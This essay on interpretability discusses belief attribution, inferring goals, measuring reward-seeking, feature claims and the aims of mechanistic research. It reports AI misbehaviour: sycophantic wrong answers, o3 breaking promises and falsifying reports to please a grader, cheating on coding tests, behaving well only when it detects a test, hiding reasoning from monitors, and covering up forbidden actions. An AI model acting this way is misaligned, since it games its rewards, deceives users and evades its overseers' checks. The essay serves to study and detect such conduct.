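Friedman and Duede's best example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as settled when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. For example, a lawyer may accept in court that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and should stay the same when only the stakes change, whereas acceptance can depend on the stakes. Both guide behaviour, have to be fairly consistent, and occur in every subject area. A probe could therefore find a state that meets most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief when the model only accepts the claim.

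Suppose the sycophantic chatbot has agreed that 36 + 59 is 85, and the user then says that the total is a dose of medicine. This raises the stakes but adds no evidence about the sum. If the chatbot switches to 95, it seems to have accepted 85 without believing it. The experimenter could then keep the stakes fixed and add evidence, such as a calculator's result, to see whether that also changes the answer.

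No single probe reading could replace this comparison, so Friedman and Duede are right that context matters. But the behaviour is ambiguous too, because perhaps the chatbot believed 85 at first and the mention of medicine made it work the sum out more carefully. Using a probe in both conversations could help decide between these explanations. If the reading is 95 both times while the answer changes from 85 to 95, the chatbot probably had the right result throughout and answered 85 to go along with the user. If the reading changes with the answer, a change of belief is more likely, provided that the probe works equally well in both conversations. The example therefore supports varying the context, but not leaving the internal evidence until later.

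### An agent that always picks the left box

Goals are also hard to attribute because the same action can be consistent with opposite goals if the agent may be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which measures how much it wants each outcome, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

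Take an agent that always picks the left of two boxes. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wants the left box and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher reward |
| It wants the right box and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Pick the lower reward |
| It wants neither | 0 | 0 | Pick left, whatever the rewards |

Someone who wanted to help this agent could not tell whether giving it the left box would please it, harm it or make no difference. Watching for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour.

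The natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Let $K$ be that length. For any account $(p, R)$ that fits the behaviour,

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c \qquad\text{and}\qquad K(-p, -R) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the rewards, $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, and $c$ is small in any reasonable programming language. The first inequality holds because a program that contains the true account can run it to obtain the behaviour, then add "and it wants nothing". The second holds because reversing both the wants and the planner takes only two minus signs. So simplicity can't rule out an agent without wants, and it hardly distinguishes an agent's real wants from their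 exact opposite.

The wrong account of human behaviour may even be simpler than the right one. A sensible description of what people want has to include the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and how much it affects what they will pay for wine. An account on which people want nothing can omit these details and only list what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but do not prove it.

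They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and how rational they are, because people often agree in these judgements and couldn't have learned the assumptions from behaviour alone. Interpretationists build such an assumption into their definition of wanting. If wanting something means being disposed to do what one believes would bring it about, the perverse chooser is impossible. Chalmers thinks some version of this principle is part of what "belief" and "desire" mean. That seems right as a general rule, but an interpreter who applied it to every action could never count an action as a mistake.

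Looking inside the network can rule out some explanations of the agent's behaviour. If the network computes a number for each box and the agent picks the box with the larger number, it isn't simply following a rule to pick the left one. But saying that the number measures desire rather than dislike still assumes that the agent picks what it wants.

Changing the agent's beliefs helps in a similar way. Suppose the agent thinks the left box holds an apple and the right one a pear, and someone convinces it that the boxes have been swapped. An agent that wants the apple will now pick the box on the right, and so will one that wants the pear and chooses perversely. An agent that picks left out of habit will still pick the box on the left.

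### Separating the grader from the developer

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed models' beliefs to distinguish between two possible goals. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model trying to please the grader behaves the same way as one trying to follow the developers' intentions. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

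The researchers trained copies of each model on invented articles, memos and style guides that described what the grader and another party prefer. In one copy's documents, for example, the grader favours single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership favours double ones. In the other copy's, the preferences are reversed. The documents, about 4,600 for each party's preference, described only what the parties want, never how AI models behave. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise a test.

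The two parties have to disagree because of a problem in earlier trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style. With opposed preferences, a model can't please one party by following the other. Let $r_1$ be how often a model shows some feature when it believes that the grader wants the feature and the other party doesn't, and let $r_2$ be how often it does so when it believes the reverse. The measure that Højmark and colleagues use is

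$$\ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_2}{1-r_2}$$

which compares the odds of the feature on a logarithmic scale. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

They first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the method showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader, though less than before that training. The method therefore seems more reliable for detecting changes than for measuring how reward-seeking a single model is.

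The main experiment used four saved versions from one training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader on matters of style when the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their preferences among those other parties changed much less. This counts against the explanation that the model was increasingly defying its developers, because such a model should also have sided more and more with users against the leadership.

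Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. Different motives should lead to different results.

| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the grader | Breaks the promise | Keeps it |
| Pleasing the leadership | Keeps it | Breaks the promise |
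| Finishing the task regardless | Breaks the promise | Breaks the promise |
| Honesty regardless | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Early version of o3: promises broken | 40% | 24% |
| Late version of o3: promises broken | 87% | 9% |

Switching the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The late version's results clearly fit the first motive best. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern. The early version's results fit none of the motives well.

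Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. The training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. Models did not always recall the implanted beliefs while working, so a small gap could mean either that a model doesn't care about the grader or that it didn't recall those beliefs. The extra training may also have changed the models in other ways. The method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its goals.

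For an interpretationist, having the goal mostly consists in choosing the grader's side whenever the two conflict. A representationalist would also want to find an internal state that represents the grader and causes those choices. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence of this kind from a different model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. When Anthropic researchers suppressed that model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

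## What it means to understand a model at each level

When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader, they gained some control over the model. People call this "understanding", and they use the same word for predicting what a model will do and for explaining why it would have acted differently under other conditions. It is possible to have one of these three abilities without the others.

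### Prediction, control and explanation

A pattern can help us predict something without helping us control it. In an example from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks, so a report of an attack lets us predict above-average sales with 85% confidence. Catching the sharks would not reduce sales, because hot weather and crowded beaches probably cause both the attacks and the higher sales.

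Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case in which researchers could control a model's behaviour without being able to explain much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misbehaviour rate of 0% in Anthropic's alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Researchers derived a pattern for "this is a test" from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations while the model ran, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had what Google DeepMind calls a "highly incomplete understanding" of what was happening inside Sonnet. In such work, it is also hard to rule out that the subtraction changes the behaviour through some side effect.

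An explanation, in the philosopher James Woodward's sense, lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. The traced circuit for 36 + 59 does this. If Claude 3.5 Haiku combines a rough size of 92 with a last digit of 5, then changing only that digit to 3 should change the answer from 95 to 93. Someone who knew only the model's answers would have no reason to expect this.

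Descriptions of a model's behaviour are useful for predicting what it will do and often for controlling it. A user who notices that a chatbot adds numbers more accurately when nobody suggests an answer can use this without knowing why it happens. But the pattern may disappear when the developer retrains the model, and the description doesn't help the user predict whether it will.

A conceptual model can predict behaviour in situations nobody has tried and suggest what to train a model on, but it explains behaviour only if it is right about the cause. For example, "it is hiding something" predicts the same denials from Alice, a character who lies about the 2024 Olympics, and Bob, a character who knows nothing about them, but it is right only about Alice. Giving each character a good reason to be frank could reveal the difference, because Alice might then tell the truth and Bob couldn't.

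A description of a model's mechanism can explain its answers and allow finer control than any prompt. It is less useful for prediction, because the quickest way to find out what a large model will answer is usually to run it. Someone who has all the weights can predict every answer this way without being able to explain any of them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. A pendulum's positions over an hour reduce to an equation and a starting position, and anyone who grasps the equation understands the pendulum. Compression alone is not enough for understanding, since a zip file is shorter than the original but usually no easier to follow.

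### The definition of a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a mechanistic explanation of a neural network to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A "model-level" explanation is about the network itself. A chatbot or coding agent is a larger system that also includes the software that picks the tokens, and often tools or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that "though models may think, only systems behave". Explaining each network may therefore not be enough to explain a team of agents, just as studying one bird may not explain how a flock moves.

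An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. "The ether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a sequence of causes but is not ontic, because there is no ether. Explanations that people value only as rules of thumb are not ontic either. In an ontic explanation of a network, the features must be real parts of the network. The no-miracles argument is meant to justify believing that they are.

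A "causal-mechanistic" explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" doesn't qualify, because it names real things but gives no steps. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" doesn't qualify either, because it only cites a law. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the rod's atoms vibrate harder, which increases the average distance between them. "The heart exists to pump blood" isn't mechanistic because it gives a purpose. The definition therefore seems to exclude the part of Marr's computational level that concerns why a function suits its task, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they want explanations at that level as well.

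An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. One falsifiable explanation is that the small network for the matching puzzle checks whether symbols are the same. This turned out to be false when a third symbol was allowed.

An explanation can meet all four requirements and still be at an unhelpful level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare low-level accounts of networks to quantum mechanics, which may be correct without explaining what a biologist or social scientist wants to know.

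### Six grades of claim about a feature

Researchers who say they have "found a feature" may mean several things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates six claims that need different evidence. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

Suppose a chatbot gives doctors more technical answers about medicines, and researchers think it has a feature for "the user is a doctor".

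| Grade | What it claims | Evidence for the doctor feature |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The activations carry some information about the property | A probe picks out doctors better than someone who knows only how common they are |
| Accessibility | A stated kind of decoder reads the value to within a stated error | A weighted sum of the activations explains 95% of the variance |
| Identification | Researchers have recovered the direction in which the network stores the property | Searches on separate samples of activations return the same direction, apart from its sign and scale |
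| Functional substitution | A reconstruction can replace the activations without changing behaviour | The chatbot gives the same answers when researchers rebuild its activations from this feature and others |
| Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route | Turning it down makes the answers plainer, and does so by way of the later features that select technical terms |
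| Mechanistic faithfulness | The account predicts the results of changes that nobody used to construct it | Researchers correctly predict which later features and which words will change when they turn it up for a worried parent |

Whether a feature is accessible depends on the decoder. Suppose a network stores "doctor" and "writes in French" in a single number, adding 1 if the user is a doctor and subtracting 1 if the user writes in French. A decoder with two ReLU units can detect doctors from positive values and French from negative ones. It fails only for doctors who write in French, because their value is 0, the same as for users with neither property. If the properties are independent and each occurs in 1% of users, this decoder explains about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the properties are. A poor score from a linear probe is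 therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

A perfect probe can also point in the wrong direction for an intervention. Suppose instead that two numbers store two features, with "doctor" in the direction (1, 0) and "uses medical jargon" in the direction (1, 1). A doctor who uses jargon then gives (2, 1). Subtracting the second number from the first always gives the right value for "doctor", so a probe can simply use the weights (1, −1). But

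$$(1, -1) = 2\,(1, 0) - (1, 1)$$

so a researcher who tried to turn up "doctor" by adding the probe's weights to the activations would add two units of "doctor" and take away one unit of "jargon". The feature is fully accessible, but the researcher has not identified its direction.

A substitute that preserves the model's behaviour may compute it differently. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well on several common tests as fully trained ones. High scores on those tests therefore can't be good evidence that a method has identified the network's own features.

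Shi and colleagues warn that the later claims among the six do not always imply the earlier ones. For example, subtracting the "test" pattern from Sonnet 4.5 changed its behaviour, which is some evidence of causal deployment, but doing so did not require reconstructing the activations. Only mechanistic faithfulness fully meets the standard of explaining what would have happened under other conditions.

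### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether perfect recordings and unlimited experiments would lead to the higher grades of understanding, using a chip that engineers already understood completely. The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the silicon under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulation accurate enough to run the old games. Jonas and Kording treated three of these games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as behaviours of an animal, and applied the standard methods of neuroscience.

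The researchers knew what a good explanation of how the chip works would look like. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding the contents of two registers, which each store one byte. The part that adds contains one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates, which are built from transistors. Electrical engineering students routinely learn this.

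One analysis sorted a chip's transistors into types by their connections. Some of the types made sense, such as one whose members hold the chip's stored state. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the sorting did not reveal how the chip carries out an instruction.

Jonas and Kording also removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining few hundred stopped some games but not others, and a careless researcher might conclude that some of these transistors are specific to *Donkey Kong*. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that aren't specific to any game. For example, if only *Donkey Kong*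 needed a certain carry while starting up, removing a transistor that helps compute that carry would stop only *Donkey Kong*.

They also examined when individual transistors switch, how their activity is correlated, the activity of whole regions, and recordings of the entire chip. Many of the measurements looked surprisingly like those from brains. The analyses revealed structure in the data, but not the chip's hierarchy of instructions, registers, adders and gates.

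Removing transistors showed that a part matters but not what it does, so it fell short of understanding. This was partly because of the behaviours chosen. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the removals would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of starting a game, which involves a great many. Researchers who study addition in language models do isolate one operation. They can also swap activations between inputs, which tests what information a part carries as well as whether the system needs it. The study is therefore a strong argument against expecting more data and standard analyses to produce understanding by themselves, but a weaker one against experiments that test a specific algorithm.

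Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems whose workings are known before trusting them on a brain. This is good advice for neural networks too, and some researchers follow it by training small models with known circuits. But a trained network may not have a hierarchy as tidy as a chip's.

### How training produces mechanisms

An engineer can explain why a chip contains an adder by saying what its designers wanted. Nobody designed the circuits in a language model, so the corresponding explanation has to come from training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that a theory of this process is emerging, and they call it learning mechanics. They compare training to the motion of an object under a force. The object's position corresponds to the list of all the weights, $\theta$, and at each step training moves it according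 to

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $L$ is the error on the training data, $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Researchers know this rule exactly and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues therefore see complexity, not opacity, as the main obstacle to a theory.

A simple case shows what such a theory can explain. Take again the unit that only multiplies, whose output $cbx$ reveals only the product of its two weights. Now train it to output $6x$, using the error $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(cb-6)^2$ and very small steps. The two weights then change so that

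$$\frac{d(b^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(c^2)}{dt} = -2\,cb\,(cb-6)$$

Because $b^2$ and $c^2$ always change by the same amount, the difference between them stays as it was at the start.

| Weights at the start | Weights after training | Output |
|---|---|---|
| $b = 0.1,\ c = 0.2$ | $b \approx 2.45,\ c \approx 2.45$ | $6x$ |
| $b = 1,\ c = 5$ | $b \approx 1.19,\ c \approx 5.04$ | $6x$ |

Reading the first unit's weights shows that they are almost equal, but explaining why, or working out what they would have been if training had started differently, requires knowing how the unit was trained.

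Simon and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence that a theory is possible. These include solvable cases, such as networks that only multiply and add, and simplifications that appear as networks become infinitely wide or deep. They also cite simple laws, such as those relating a model's performance to its size, progress in separating the effects of settings such as the step size, and regularities that recur across networks. The theory they expect would start from first principles, make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and have explicit limits on where it applies. It would mostly describe coarse averages, much as the physics of gases describes pressure rather than the path of each molecule.

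Understanding one finished network need not include understanding its training. A traced circuit can explain an answer without any account of how the circuit formed, just as someone can explain how a watch keeps time without knowing how it was made. But people also want to know whether the next model will have the same circuit, or whether other data would have prevented a bad habit, and they can't learn this from a description of one finished network. If understanding a model includes answering these questions, it has to include how training produces mechanisms.

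Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will serve as the physics of deep learning, and research on mechanisms as its biology. They concede that theory still plays little part in everyday model training. The theory also focuses on averages, which is a limitation for anyone worried about a particular model. A formula could predict a model's average error very accurately without helping to predict whether the model will blackmail an engineer.

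### A complete account or a useful one

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team wanted to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that the team had shifted its priorities substantially over the previous year. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research on describing models at different levels of abstraction.

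One reason for the change is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did these things, and they can't wait for a complete account of its mechanisms.

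Some of the most promising tools put internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. AI agents were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model with this tool than without it.

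The training does not explicitly reward faithful texts. The two copies could in principle come to use a word in a private sense, which would let them rebuild the activation well but mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the texts became more informative during training, and they checked their audit findings with independent methods. Anthropic already bases some monitors on tools that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

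The strongest argument for the pragmatic aim is that it lets researchers find out when they are wrong. A Google DeepMind team, which made a similar change a year before Anthropic's announcement, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged them mainly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with few active units. The scores improved, but nobody knew how good a score had to be. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on interpretable features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but for the most part they didn't. Sparse autoencoders also did no better than simple subtraction at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests. Such tasks can test understanding as well as control. For example, researchers can try to uncover a goal that somebody else has hidden in a model.

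The more ambitious aim matters most to people who want to know that a model does not have a hidden goal. A tool that covers only part of a model can find such a goal, but if it finds nothing, the goal may lie in the rest. A deceptive AI could also tell its developers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processes would presumably be much harder. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* calls this reasoning "simple and compelling" but rejects the conclusion that we must rely on interpretability, describing the argument as an isolated demand for rigour. That objection is fair given present interpretability methods, which can also miss things, but it does not count against trying to build more complete ones.

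A complete account may also be closer than it seemed. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single units appeared to mix unrelated concepts, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, attributes most of this to flaws in older architectures and to weak tools. When researchers first studied the image model InceptionV1, almost no units in its last layer were interpretable. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them are. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that people can now understand most units even in models with trillions of parameters. If it is right, researchers can study networks directly instead of through an imperfect copy. They would still have to explain how the units work together, which the neuroscientists' methods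 failed to do for a chip with only 3,510 transistors.

Google DeepMind does not rule out complete reverse engineering and calls it "one bet among several". The pragmatic tools are clearly the better choice for a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model. But a regulator who wants proof that the model has no hidden goals needs something much closer to a complete account, which nobody can supply yet.
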